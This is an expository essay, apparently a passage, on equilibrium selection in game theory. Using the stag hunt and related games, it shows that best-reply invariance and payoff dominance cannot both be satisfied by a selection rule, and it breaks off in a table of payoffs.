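# Best-reply invariance and payoff dominance: a conflict in equilibrium selection

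## Games with several equilibria and the search for one rule

In game theory, equilibrium selection is the problem of choosing one equilibrium in a game that has several. A game is a situation in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own, and an equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only their own choice. Many games have more than one equilibrium, so the concept of equilibrium alone does not determine what rational participants will do in them. A selection rule is meant to determine this by selecting one equilibrium for every game in some class.

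In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed criteria that select one equilibrium as the solution of any game in which the players cannot make binding agreements. Two attractive requirements for such a rule conflict. Best-reply invariance requires the rule to choose the same equilibrium in two games whenever the same actions are optimal in both, given the same expectations about the other players. Payoff dominance requires the rule never to choose an equilibrium when another gives every player a higher payoff. Harsanyi and Selten gave precedence to payoff dominance, but Harsanyi reversed that decision in his new 1995 theory.

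### The stag hunt

A finite game in normal form consists of a set of players and, for each player, a finite set of actions and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of actions. The number measures how good the outcome is for that player, all things considered. If a hunter cares whether his neighbour eats, his payoffs already include that. The players choose simultaneously and independently. The game is non-cooperative, which means that nobody enforces promises between the players.

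Two hunters each choose whether to go after a stag (action a), which they can catch only together, or hares (action b), which one hunter can catch alone. In each cell of the table, the row hunter's payoff comes first.

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **b** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both choose a, each gets 4. If both choose b, they compete for the hares and get 2 each. If they choose differently, the one who hunts the stag gets nothing and the other gets all the hares, worth 3. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) uses these payoffs, which differ slightly from those in a game that the game theorist Robert Aumann discussed in 1990. There are many versions of the stag hunt. *Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1991) allows any number of players, who choose between a safe action that pays a fixed amount and a risky one whose payoff rises with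 the number of players who choose it.

A hunter who must decide without seeing the other's choice needs a belief, which is a probability for each thing the other might do. Write p for the probability that the other plays a. Then the two actions have these expected payoffs:

- a pays 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p
- b pays 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

A best reply to a belief is an action that maximises the player's expected payoff given that belief. Here a is the best reply when 4p exceeds 2 + p, or when p is above 2/3, and b is the best reply when p is below 2/3. At 2/3 both actions have an expected payoff of 8/3, so the hunter is indifferent. A hunter who thinks the other is somewhat more likely than not to go for the stag, say with probability 0.6, should therefore still go for hares.

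A player may also choose at random, using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over the player's own actions. Nash, in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), extended the payoff functions to mixed strategies by taking expectations, as above. One hunter's mixed strategy and the other hunter's belief about him are both probability distributions over his actions, and van Damme allows both readings. "He plays a with probability 2/3" can describe either a deliberate lottery or his partner's uncertainty about him.

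A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which every player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. *Nash's interpretations of equilibrium* (Streb, 2015) quotes Nash's first definition, in which one combination counters another if each player's strategy in the first is the best available against the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a combination that counters itself. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

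The stag hunt has three equilibria. Both hunters playing a is an equilibrium, since a hunter who switched to b would get 3 instead of 4. Both playing b is also an equilibrium, since a hunter who switched to a would get 0 instead of 2. In the third, each hunter plays a with probability 2/3, which makes the other indifferent between a and b. Van Damme reports a theorem that a typical game with k equilibria in unmixed actions has at least 2k − 1 equilibria in all. With k equal to 2, the stag hunt has exactly this minimum of three.

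The mixed equilibrium is fragile in a way that the other two are not, because each hunter could switch to playing a for certain, b for certain, or any other mixture and still be playing a best reply. The other two equilibria, where both play a or both play b, are strict, which means that each player's action is the *only* best reply to what the others do.

A player's incentive to stay at a strict equilibrium depends on the deviation loss, the amount the player loses by switching while the others stay. At the a-equilibrium, a hunter who switches to b gets 3 instead of 4, a loss of 1. At the b-equilibrium, a hunter who switches to a gets 0 instead of 2, a loss of 2. The belief at which the hunter is indifferent is the loss at the b-equilibrium divided by the sum of the losses, 2/(1 + 2) = 2/3. This belief depends only on the two losses, not on the absolute sizes of the payoffs.

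They come back in the comparison that most people make first. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player more, and the a-equilibrium, with 4 for each, payoff-dominates the b-equilibrium, with 2 for each. Both hunters agree about which of the two they would rather be in. Neither can move them from one to the other alone, though, and b is the safer choice, since it pays at least 2 whatever the other does while a can pay nothing. (Harsanyi and Selten's measure of this kind of safety, risk dominance, compares the products of the players' deviation losses.)

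### Why one answer seems necessary

Nash gave an argument for equilibrium that makes having several equilibria look like a serious defect in a game. The argument appears near the end of his 1950 doctoral thesis and in none of his other publications. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) reproduces it. Nash asked what a rational prediction of rational players' behaviour would be. He assumed that "a rational prediction should be unique", that the players can deduce and use it, and that knowing it gives none of them a reason to act against it. He concluded that the prediction must be an equilibrium.

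The stag hunt illustrates the reasoning. Suppose both hunters have read a textbook of rational play that recommends a to the first hunter and b to the second. The first hunter, expecting b from his partner, would get 0 by obeying and 2 by switching to b. The second, expecting a, would get 3 by obeying and 4 by switching to a. Each rejects the advice because he believes the other will follow it. A textbook that recommends a to both hunters, or b to both, does not have this problem.

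The argument shows only that if there is a unique rational prediction, it is an equilibrium. It does not prove that such a prediction exists, or show how to find it when there are several equilibria. The textbook also cannot just recommend "some equilibrium", because one hunter may then aim for the a-equilibrium and the other for the b-equilibrium. Both would have followed the advice, but they would get 0 and 3, and their choices would not form an equilibrium.

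One way out is to let the theory recommend a set of actions for each player instead of a single action. Van Damme reasons that every action in a player's set must then be a best reply to some belief that gives positive probability only to actions in the other players' sets; otherwise the others would know that he will not play it. The actions in the largest sets that meet this condition are called rationalisable. One finds them by repeatedly deleting actions that are not best replies to any belief about the others' remaining actions. In some games this leaves a single action for each player, but in the stag hunt it deletes nothing, because a and b are each a best reply to the belief that the other player will choose the same action.

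Another approach is to make the definition of equilibrium stricter. Selten began this line of work with tests that remove equilibria resting on threats nobody would carry out, or equilibria that fail once players make mistakes with tiny probabilities. These tests are important in other games, but they do not help here, because a small chance of a mistake leaves a hunter's belief far above 2/3 at the a-equilibrium and far below it at the b-equilibrium. According to van Damme, any strict equilibrium passes every test of this sort proposed by the time of his survey.

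One can also doubt that rational players need a common theory. Nash's thesis contains a second interpretation of equilibrium, which he called "mass-action". Large populations play the game repeatedly, without necessarily understanding its structure, and each person gradually learns which actions pay. If the frequencies of these actions settle down, they do so at an equilibrium. Under this interpretation, having several equilibria is not a problem. People in one valley may hunt stags while people in the next hunt hares, because the two valleys have different histories. According to Streb, the two interpretations differ in what the players know. Players who know the structure of the game can use its solution to predict each other, while those who don't have to adjust to experience.

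I find no way for the mass-action reading to help two strangers who meet once.

The players have no shared history to learn from. They share only the game and their ability to reason about it. Nash's first interpretation is the relevant one here, and it requires a unique answer.

### Three postulates

Harsanyi and Selten accepted this and set out to supply the answer. Van Damme derives their theory from three postulates about what a theory of rationality should recommend.

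*Uniqueness.* The theory recommends exactly one combination of strategies in each game.

*Self-enforcement.* No player who expects the others to follow the recommendation gains by departing from it. The recommendation is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

The rule's recommendation depends only on the game's mathematical structure, not on its context. Harsanyi and Selten called this the assumption of endogenous expectations, meaning that players derive their expectations of each other from the game itself, not from custom, the names of the actions or earlier events.

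The last postulate is the most contestable. If two people can win a prize by naming the same English city, they would do well to say "London" because it is famous. But its fame is not part of the payoffs, so a theory based only on the game's structure cannot use it.

The postulate also affects which equilibrium can be chosen when the players' interests conflict. In the battle of the sexes, two players can each insist or yield. If exactly one insists, that player gets 3 and the other gets 1; otherwise both get 0. The game has two strict equilibria, one favouring each player, but the players' positions are identical, so nothing in the game's structure justifies favouring either of them. A theory that obeys the three postulates must therefore choose the symmetric equilibrium, in which each player insists with probability 3/4 and has an expected payoff of only 3/4.

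Suppose that, before this game begins, the first player can leave with a sure 2. If she stays, her partner might reason that she would not have given up 2 unless she meant to hold out for 3, and so yield. Harsanyi and Selten's theory rules out this inference. The remaining game has the same structure as before, so it has the same solution, and the partner must regard her staying as a mistake. Van Damme points out that a theory that allows the inference must give up uniqueness, because the same reasoning favours the second player when he is the one who could have left. Van Damme considers the two approaches incompatible but each coherent, and leaves the choice to the reader.

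### What axioms do, and how they collide

The postulates narrow the options but don't determine which equilibrium to choose in the stag hunt. Both strict equilibria of that game are symmetric and self-enforcing, and a rule that always selected either one would give a unique answer. Choosing between them requires axioms, which are conditions that a selection rule must meet across all the games in its class. One states these conditions before knowing which rule, if any, meets them.

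Nash had used axioms to select a single solution to the bargaining problem, in which two people can divide a gain if they agree on how, and get nothing extra if they do not. When he modelled the problem as a game in which both state their demands at once, there was a continuum of equilibria, because every efficient pair of demands was one. His axiomatic treatment instead set out conditions that a reasonable solution should meet. Kuhn and colleagues list four: rescaling a person's utility does not change the solution, no other agreement is better for both, removing agreements that were not chosen makes no difference, and people in identical positions get identical results. Only the agreement that maximises the product of the two people's gains meets all four.

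With fewer axioms, many solutions would have survived, but adding more might have ruled out every solution, even if each added axiom looked reasonable on its own. The battle of the sexes is a small example. "Treat players in identical positions identically" and "choose a strict equilibrium whenever the game has one" are both hard to object to, but no rule can satisfy both in this game because its only symmetric equilibrium is the mixed one. Both players also do worse in that equilibrium than in either strict equilibrium, so symmetry also conflicts with payoff dominance if that axiom applies to every equilibrium of every game.

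Conflicts between axioms are harder to notice when one of them connects different games. Payoff dominance restricts the choice within a single game, and in the stag hunt it excludes the b-equilibrium. Best-reply invariance requires only that the rule make the same choice in every game with the same best replies, so by itself it excludes no equilibrium of the stag hunt. Together, the two axioms require the rule to choose a in all those games. If the b-equilibrium is better for everyone in even one of them, no rule can satisfy both axioms. This conflict doesn't depend on symmetry, because both strict equilibria of the stag hunt treat the hunters alike. It depends on which changes to the payoffs leave the best replies the same.

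## Which changes of names and payoffs should leave the choice unchanged

Anyone writing down a game must decide arbitrarily which hunter is the row player, which action is called a, and what unit measures each hunter's satisfaction. An invariance axiom lists changes that must not affect which equilibrium a rule selects, beginning with changes to details like these. Each addition to the list makes the rule treat more games alike, which leaves less information for choosing between equilibria. Hardly anyone objects to ignoring names. Best-reply invariance is far more demanding, because it lets the selection depend only on what each player would choose under each belief.

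### Renaming players and actions

A renaming gives the players new positions and each player's actions new names, both one-to-one. Suppose it turns game G into game G′. A selection rule F respects the renaming if F(G′) is F(G) under the new names. Germano calls such renamings symmetry operations in *On Some Geometry and Equivalence Classes of Normal Form Games*. Each combines a permutation of players who have equally many actions with a permutation of every player's own actions.

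The axiom restricts a rule most when a renaming turns a game into itself, because F(G) must then equal its own renamed version. In the battle of the sexes, swapping the players reproduces the game but exchanges its two strict equilibria, so the rule can select only the mixed one. The axiom never rules out every equilibrium, because Nash proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every finite game has one that all its symmetries leave unchanged.

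The symmetry is harder to see in the usual story of a couple choosing between the opera and a boxing match. Being together at the opera gives her 3 and him 1, being together at the boxing gives her 1 and him 3, and being apart gives both of them 0. Swapping only the players or only the events changes the game, but swapping both leaves it unchanged. The rule must therefore again choose the mixed equilibrium, in which each goes to their own favourite event with probability 3/4.

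The axiom can lower players' payoffs even when they have no conflict of interest. Two motorists approach each other on a road without a custom, and each picks the left or the right. Each gets 1 if they pick the same side and 0 otherwise, so both ways of matching are equilibria. Exchanging "left" and "right" for both motorists leaves the game unchanged, so a rule that respects renaming must have each motorist pick either side with probability 1/2. They then fail to match half the time. With n interchangeable options, they match with probability 1/n. If the two-sided game instead gives each motorist 1.01 when both pick the right, the exchange changes the game, and the axiom allows a rule that selects the right for both. This small change in payoffs can therefore raise each motorist's expected payoff from 0.5 to 1.01.

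Hillas and Kohlberg (1996) argue in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium* that players' names are irrelevant to whether a way of playing is self-enforcing, but may well affect which equilibrium people actually play. This limits the case for this axiom and matters for the stronger axioms too.

In the stag hunt, the axiom excludes neither strict equilibrium, because the hunters choose the same strategy in each and swapping the names a and b gives a different game.

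### Rescaling one player's payoffs

Own rescaling replaces player i's payoff function u by

u′ = αu + β, with α > 0,

where α and β are numbers that may differ from player to player. The reason for ignoring it lies in what a payoff measures. In this theory payoffs are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which summarise a person's preferences over lotteries. Suppose a hunter is indifferent between having all the hares for certain and a lottery that gives the shared stag with probability 3/4 and nothing with probability 1/4. If we assign 4 to the stag and 0 to nothing, the hares get 3. If we assign 47 and 7 instead, the hares get 37, since 3/4 × 47 + 1/4 × 7 = 37. Both sets of numbers describe the same hunter. Utilities have no natural zero and no natural unit, much as a temperature can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

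A rule that respects own rescaling cannot add up or compare the payoffs of different players. For example, a rule might choose the equilibrium with the largest total payoff. In the battle of the sexes, both strict equilibria have a total of 4. Multiplying the first player's payoffs by 10 makes the totals 31 and 13, so the rule chooses the equilibrium she prefers. Multiplying the second player's payoffs by 10 instead makes it choose the other one, so the choice depends on the units used for each player's payoffs.

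Changing the unit of a player's payoffs doesn't affect comparisons among that player's own payoffs. In the stag hunt, a hunter's deviation loss at the b-equilibrium is twice his loss at the a-equilibrium in any units. Products of deviation losses also keep their order, because changing one player's unit multiplies the products at both equilibria by the same number. Payoff dominance is preserved too, because if every player gets more at one equilibrium than at another, each still does after rescaling.

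Isomorphism invariance combines invariance to renaming and to own rescaling. The combination is stronger than it looks because rescaling can reveal symmetries. If the second player's payoffs in the battle of the sexes are 30 and 10 while the first player's remain 3 and 1, swapping the players no longer reproduces the table. Dividing the second player's payoffs by 10 restores the symmetry, so the rule must choose the mixed equilibrium here too.

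### Adding amounts that depend on what the others do

Suppose that an uncle promises the row hunter 5 whenever the *column* hunter goes for the stag. The row hunter's own choice does not affect whether he gets the money. If the column hunter plays a, the row hunter's payoffs from a and b rise from 4 and 3 to 9 and 8. If the column hunter plays b, they remain 0 and 2. Action a now has an expected payoff of 9p and action b has one of 2 + 6p, so a is still the best reply exactly when p exceeds 2/3.

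The uncle's gift is an opponent-dependent constant. In general, such constants turn player i's payoff function into

u′(own action, others' actions) = α u(own action, others' actions) + β(others' actions), with α > 0.

Own rescaling is the special case in which β is the same for all of the others' actions. Best replies never change because, under any belief about the others' actions, the expected payoff of each of player i's actions becomes α times its old value plus the expected value of β. That added amount is the same whichever action player i chooses.

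Hillas and Kohlberg apply this to a stag hunt with larger numbers:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 9, 9 | 0, 7 |
| **B** | 7, 0 | 8, 8 |

They subtract 7 from player 1's payoff whenever player 2 plays L, and 7 from player 2's payoff whenever player 1 plays T:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 8, 8 |

In both games player 1 should play T when the probability of L is above 0.8 and B when it is below, and the same threshold applies to player 2. Hillas and Kohlberg conclude that the same behaviour is self-enforcing in both games, although the games differ in which equilibrium is better for both players.

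This axiom needs a separate justification because adding a constant that depends on the opponent's action changes the situation itself. A hunter would value a gift from his uncle that depends on what his partner does, and it would make him care more about his partner's action. The gift changes his preferences over outcomes but leaves the comparison of his own actions unchanged, so the axiom rests on the claim that only this comparison should matter to the choice of an equilibrium.

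A hunter's partner acts differently at the stag hunt's two strict equilibria, so adding a suitable constant to the hunter's payoffs for each of the partner's actions can make either equilibrium give that hunter the higher payoff. A rule whose choice is unaffected by these additions therefore cannot use the fact that a hunter gets 4 at one equilibrium and 2 at the other. It can use the deviation losses, because each of them compares two of the hunter's own actions while the partner's action stays fixed.

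### Equal best replies

Best-reply invariance is defined directly in terms of behaviour rather than by a formula. If two games have the same players and actions, and every player has the same best replies to every belief in both, the rule must choose the same equilibrium in both. Two such games have the same equilibria because an equilibrium consists of best replies.

How much does this add to opponent-dependent constants? Morris and Ui (2003), in *Best Response Equivalence*, answer by separating three relations between games:

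- Two games are *von Neumann–Morgenstern equivalent* if own rescaling and opponent-dependent constants turn one into the other. Equivalently, for each player there is one positive number w such that switching between any two actions changes the player's payoff in the one game by w times as much as in the other, whatever the others do.
- They are *better-response equivalent* if, for any two of a player's actions and any belief, both games agree on which of the two is better.
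- They are *best-response equivalent* if they agree on which actions are best overall, for every belief.

Each relation implies the next. A player's best actions are those at least as good as every other action, so two games with the same pairwise comparisons also have the same best actions. The converse can fail, because two games may have the same best actions but rank the remaining actions differently.

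With two actions, knowing which is best gives the full ranking, so better-response and best-response equivalence coincide. Leaving aside certain ties, both also coincide with von Neumann–Morgenstern equivalence if neither action strictly dominates the other, meaning that neither gives a higher payoff whatever the others do. This is true of the stag hunt, where a hunter's best replies depend only on the threshold 2/3 and which action is best on each side of it. In any other game with the same threshold and the same best action on each side, that hunter's payoffs differ from those in the stag hunt only by a factor and two constants. A two-player, two-action game has eight payoffs, but when it has two strict equilibria, a rule that respects best-reply invariance can use only each player's threshold and which action is best on each side of it.

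When one action strictly dominates another, two games can have the same best replies without being von Neumann–Morgenstern equivalent. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. Defecting is better by 1 whatever the other player does. If the lone defector gets 7 instead of 3, defecting is better by 5 against a cooperator and still by 1 against a defector. Defecting is the best reply to every belief in both games, but they are not equivalent because no single factor turns the advantages 1 and 1 into 5 and 1. This does not affect selection here, because in a two-player, two-action game a strictly dominated action leaves only one equilibrium unless the other player is indifferent.

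The gap matters when each player has three actions. Morris and Ui use a symmetric two-player game whose payoffs depend on two positive numbers, x and y. Each entry in the table is the row player's payoff.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | x | −x | −2x |
| **2** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | −2y | −y | y |

If the opponent plays the three actions with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, action 1 is at least as good as action 2 when p₁ ≥ p₂ + 2p₃, and action 3 is at least as good as action 2 when p₃ ≥ p₂ + 2p₁. Neither condition depends on x or y. The comparison between actions 1 and 3 does, but it never determines the best action, because whenever action 1 is at least as good as action 2 it is better than action 3, and whenever action 3 is at least as good as action 2 it is better than action 1. For example, if the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the payoffs from actions 1, 2 and 3 are −0.5x,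 0 and −0.8y. Action 1 is better than action 3 when x = y = 1 and worse when x = 2 and y = 1, but the player chooses action 2 in both games.

Together, best-reply invariance and isomorphism invariance can force a rule to select an equilibrium that is worse for both players. The game has three strict equilibria, in which both players choose the same action, with payoffs of x, 0 and y for each player. When x = y = 1, exchanging actions 1 and 3 leaves the game unchanged, so a rule that respects renaming must give them equal probability. Action 2 is the only best reply to an opponent who does that, so the rule must select the equilibrium in which both play 2 and get 0. By best-reply invariance, it must make the same choice for all positive x and y. When x = 100 and y = 1, exchanging actions 1 and 3 changes the game, and both players could get 100 by playing 1, but the rule must still select the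 equilibrium that gives them 0. An axiom that covered only the addition of opponent-dependent constants would not force this result, because adding such constants cannot turn the game with x = y = 1 into the game with x = 100 and y = 1.

Morris and Ui explain the example with a general result, which holds for all but exceptional payoffs. Two games have the same best replies exactly when the same pairs of actions can tie for best and, for each such pair, the payoff differences in one game are a positive multiple of those in the other. The multiple may differ between pairs. In the example, 1 can tie for best with 2, and 2 with 3, but 1 and 3 never tie for best, so x and y can vary independently. If every pair of actions can tie for best, all the multiples must be equal and best-response equivalence reduces to von Neumann–Morgenstern equivalence, again apart from exceptional payoffs. This reduction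 never occurs in games with diminishing marginal returns, where the actions might be levels of effort.

One can object that rankings among losing actions are part of a player's preferences even if they never affect the choice. They also matter if an action is removed. Without action 2, the best replies in the example depend on x and y. When x = y = 1, a player chooses action 1 only if they believe the other player will choose it with probability at least 1/2, but when x = 2 and y = 1, the threshold is 5/9. Two games that a best-reply invariant rule must treat alike can therefore become games that it may treat differently when both players lose the same action.

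With three or more players, the definition must also specify which beliefs count. Morris and Ui allow any probability distribution over the others' combined actions, including ones where one opponent's choice is evidence about another's. If we allow only beliefs in which opponents choose independently, two games' best replies have to match for fewer beliefs. More pairs of games then count as equivalent, so the axiom becomes more demanding.

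### Changes that are safe in every game

Best-reply equivalence covers more than multiplying payoffs by factors and adding constants, but a formula that keeps each player's ranking of the outcomes can still change best replies. Raising every payoff to the third power, for instance, turns the stag hunt's 4, 0, 3 and 2 into 64, 0, 27 and 8. A hunter should then play a when the other plays it with probability above 8/45, or about 0.18, instead of 2/3. Best replies under uncertainty depend on the relative sizes of payoff differences, which the third power changes.

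Tewolde and Conitzer, in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best-Response Sets*, prove that every other formula of this kind fails as well. Their theorem concerns separable transformations. Such a transformation assigns a function to each player and each combination of actions, and applies it to that player's payoff at that combination without looking at any other payoff. The functions can be of any kind, even discontinuous. The theorem makes three statements about a separable transformation equivalent:

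1. In every game with the given players and actions, it leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged.
2. In every such game, it leaves every player's best replies unchanged.
3. It multiplies each player's payoffs by a positive number and adds constants that depend only on the others' actions.

The proof applies the transformation to particular games. The first is a game in which every player's payoff is constant, so every combination of actions is an equilibrium. This must remain true after the transformation, so the functions for a given player cannot vary with that player's own action. The second step gives one player arbitrary payoffs and all the others constant payoffs. The others are then indifferent among their actions, so a combination is an equilibrium exactly when the first player's action is a best reply. Preserving equilibria therefore means preserving best replies. The last step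 uses a belief that divides probability equally between two actions of one opponent. Under that belief, whether an action is best can depend on whether its advantage in one case, z − w, is at least its disadvantage in the other, z′ − w′. For this comparison to give the same result after the transformation, whatever the payoffs, the functions must turn equal differences into equal differences. Increasing functions with this property are straight lines, and the lines for one player must share a slope. This slope is α, and the intercepts are the constants that depend on the opponents' actions.

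The theorem concerns formulas that preserve best replies in every game. It does not imply that two particular games with the same best replies differ only by a factor and constants, and Tewolde and Conitzer give a counterexample from earlier work by Liu. A player has three actions and the opponent has two. The player's payoffs are (6, 0), (0, 6) and (4, 4) in one game and (6, 0), (2, 5) and (4, 4) in the other. In both games, the first action is best when the opponent's first action has probability above 2/3, the second is best when that probability is below 1/3, and the third is best in between. The payoff differences between the first and third actions are the same in both games, but those between the second and third are half as large in the second game. Any formula that made this change would alter the best replies in some other game.

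A change of payoffs can preserve the equilibria of one particular game without preserving its best replies. Suppose the second player in the prisoner's dilemma gets 1 instead of 3 for defecting alone. That player's best reply to cooperation changes from defecting to cooperating, but the first player still defects whatever happens, so mutual defection remains the only equilibrium. The theorem does guarantee equal best replies when a separable transformation preserves the equilibria of every game.

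The two axioms also differ in how hard they are to check. Solving a set of linear equations and inequalities shows whether a factor and constants link two games, and this takes time polynomial in the size of the games. Liu found a polynomial-time method for deciding whether two games with two players have the same best replies. Tewolde and Conitzer prove that this question is co-NP-hard for three players who choose independently, so under standard assumptions no polynomial-time algorithm answers it in all cases. A rule can satisfy best-reply invariance without testing whether games have the same best replies, but someone who wants to check whether the axiom requires the rule to make the same choice in two games may be unable to do so.

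Germano's equivalence ignores still more differences between games. It treats two games as equivalent if, after renaming, one can be changed gradually into the other without a jump in the set of equilibria along the way. Apart from borderline cases, two-player, two-action games then fall into just three classes: those with no equilibrium in unmixed actions, those with one and those with two. No rule can ignore differences within the last class and still choose a strict equilibrium. For example, suppose a game pays both players 1 if both play a, 3 if both play b, and 0 otherwise. If the 1 gradually rises to 3 and the 3 falls to 1, a rule that chose b at the start must still choose b at the end. But exchanging the names a and b then restores the original game, in which the rule must therefore choose a. A rule that starts with a runs into the same contradiction. Best-reply invariance avoids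 it because the thresholds change along the way, so the axiom doesn't require the same choice throughout.

### The argument from each player's own decision

The main argument for best-reply invariance comes from the work of Jean-François Mertens and Elon Kohlberg on which equilibria are self-enforcing. Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, list invariance among three conditions that seem necessary for this, together with backward induction and the repeated removal of dominated actions. (Their invariance also concerns different ways of writing down the same sequence of moves.)

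Hillas and Kohlberg restate the reasoning, which they call the argument for ordinality. A recommendation fails to be self-enforcing only if some player has reason to do something else when choosing. Each player then has some belief about what the others will do and, given that belief, faces an ordinary decision problem with one decision-maker. Suppose that in two games each player has the same rational choices under every belief. Any combination of choices and beliefs that is consistent in one game must then be consistent in the other, because a player with no reason to depart from it in one game has none in the other. The two games must therefore have the same set of self-enforcing recommendations.

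The term "ordinality" can mislead here because in consumer theory it usually means that only the ranking of outcomes matters, and the third-power example shows that such rankings do not determine best replies. This argument holds fixed the set of rational choices for each belief. Mertens (2004), in *Ordinality in non cooperative games*, begins with a general definition that seems unmanageably abstract, then finds a simple equivalent that can be applied to existing solution concepts. In the version that Hillas and Kohlberg describe, two games have the same self-enforcing behaviour if they have the same actions and the same best replies whenever the others play all their actions with positive probability. Only such beliefs matter in this version because a choice counts as rational only if it remains optimal under some slight doubts about the others.

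This argument about self-enforcement is hard to fault, but a selection rule has to choose among self-enforcing equilibria. Both strict equilibria of the stag hunt are self-enforcing, and the argument shows only that both remain so when an uncle starts handing out gifts. It does not show that a rule which chose a before the gifts must choose a afterwards. The argument's proponents insist on this limit. Hillas and Kohlberg disclaim any view about the strategies players will actually use, and they quote Mertens's remark that his work contains "no argument whatsoever" for making the choice of equilibrium depend only on certain aspects of a game.

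A defender of the axiom can try to bridge the gap by asking where the players' beliefs come from. The row hunter wants to predict the column hunter. The column hunter will play a best reply to a belief about the row hunter, who will play a best reply to a belief about the column hunter, and so on. However far this reasoning goes, it involves only best replies. If rational expectations come entirely from such reasoning, a change that preserves all best replies should preserve the expectations too.

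In the stag hunt, this chain of reasoning never reaches a conclusion, because at every step a is the best reply to a and b is the best reply to b. Something else has to decide between them. It could be the position of the threshold, which best-reply invariance permits, or the fact that both hunters prefer the same equilibrium, which each can see and knows the other can see. Nothing in the argument from individual decisions rules out using this shared preference. To get from self-enforcement to selection, one has to add the premise that only individual incentives may break the tie, which a supporter of payoff dominance will reject.

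### What the best replies leave out

Daniel Jessie and Donald Saari devised a decomposition of games that isolates what the axiom discards. In a symmetric two-player, two-action game, let A be a player's payoff when both play a, B the payoff from playing a against b, C the payoff from playing b against a, and D the payoff when both play b. The decomposition replaces these four numbers by four others:

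- the strategic part against a, (A − C)/2, and the strategic part against b, (D − B)/2
- the behavioural part, (A + C − B − D)/4
- the constant, (A + B + C + D)/4

The stag hunt has A = 4, B = 0, C = 3 and D = 2. Its strategic parts are therefore 0.5 and 1, its behavioural part is 1.25 and its constant is 2.25. Adding the parts with the right signs gives back the hunter's payoffs:

| Hunter's action, partner's action | Strategic | Behavioural | Constant | Payoff |
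|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, a | +0.5 | +1.25 | 2.25 | 4 |
| b, a | −0.5 | +1.25 | 2.25 | 3 |
| a, b | −1 | −1.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| b, b | +1 | −1.25 | 2.25 | 2 |

The strategic parts measure how a hunter's own choice changes his payoff, given his partner's choice, and each is half of a deviation loss. The behavioural part measures how his partner's choice changes his payoff. Averaged over his own two actions, his payoff is 3.5 when his partner hunts the stag and 1 when his partner hunts hares. The behavioural part is half the difference, or 1.25. The constant is his average payoff over all four outcomes.

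Adding the same number to all of a player's payoffs changes only the constant. Adding a number that depends on the opponent's action can also change the behavioural part. Multiplying the payoffs by α multiplies every part by α, so the ratio of the strategic parts stays at 1 to 2. The threshold depends only on this ratio and remains 1/(0.5 + 1) = 2/3. Best replies therefore depend only on the strategic parts, and a rule that respects best-reply invariance must give the same choice whether the behavioural part is 1.25, zero or negative.

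The prisoner's dilemma shows how much two games with the same best replies can differ. With a for cooperating and b for defecting, its strategic parts are −0.5 and 0.5, its behavioural part is 1 and its constant is 1.5. If we set the behavioural part to zero, a cooperator always gets 1 and a defector always gets 2. Defecting is still the best reply to every belief, but mutual defection is now better for both players than mutual cooperation, so there is no dilemma. The conflict between individual incentives and common interest came entirely from the behavioural part, which does not affect best replies. Each game has only one equilibrium, so the choice is not in doubt, but the example makes it hard to maintain that two games with the same best replies are the same in every respect that matters.

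A defender of the axiom can answer that a hunter's payoffs already include any concern he has for his neighbour. He would gain 2.5 on average if his partner hunted the stag, which gives him a reason to hope for this but not a reason to hunt the stag himself. This is right about a single hunter with a given belief. It is less convincing as an argument about a rule for both hunters, because each hunter's effect on the other is a large part of how well the rule serves them. Experiments can also test whether people respond to the behavioural part, and Ryan Kendall has built stag hunt experiments around this decomposition.

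The behavioural part determines the choice between the two strict equilibria. A hunter gets 2 more at the a-equilibrium than at the b-equilibrium, with the strategic parts contributing −0.5 and the behavioural part 2.5.

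## Why no rule can satisfy both demands

In the stag hunt, the strategic parts of the payoffs favour b, but the behavioural part favours a by enough to make the a-equilibrium better for both hunters. The proof only requires adding a constant that depends only on the opponent's action, which can shrink the behavioural part until the b-equilibrium is better, without changing any best reply.

### Two games with the same best replies

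If we subtract 3 from each hunter's payoff whenever the other hunter plays *a*, the row hunter's payoffs against *a* fall from 4 and 3 to 1 and 0, while his payoffs against *b* remain 0 and 2. The column hunter's payoffs change in the same way.

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **b** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the other hunter plays a with probability p, the expected payoff is now p from action a and 2(1 − p) from action b. These are equal at p = 2/3. The best reply is a when p is above 2/3 and b when p is below it, as in the original game.

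Suppose that some rule satisfies both axioms. In the original game, the a-equilibrium gives each hunter 4, the mixed equilibrium 8/3 and the b-equilibrium 2. The a-equilibrium payoff-dominates the other two, so the rule must choose it. In the new game, the b-equilibrium gives each hunter 2, the a-equilibrium 1 and the mixed equilibrium 2/3, so the rule must choose the b-equilibrium. But the two games have the same best replies, so best-reply invariance requires the same choice in both, and therefore no rule can satisfy both axioms.

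Besides the two axioms, the proof assumes only that the rule covers both games and selects one equilibrium in each. Dropping a third axiom, such as the requirement to ignore the players' names, therefore would not resolve the conflict.

### The tipping point

The proof would also work if we subtracted less than 3. Let t be the amount that each hunter loses whenever the other plays a. The table gives each hunter's payoff for several values of t.

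| t | Both play a | b against a | Both play b | Mixed equilibrium | Better strict equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 8/3 | a |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | a |
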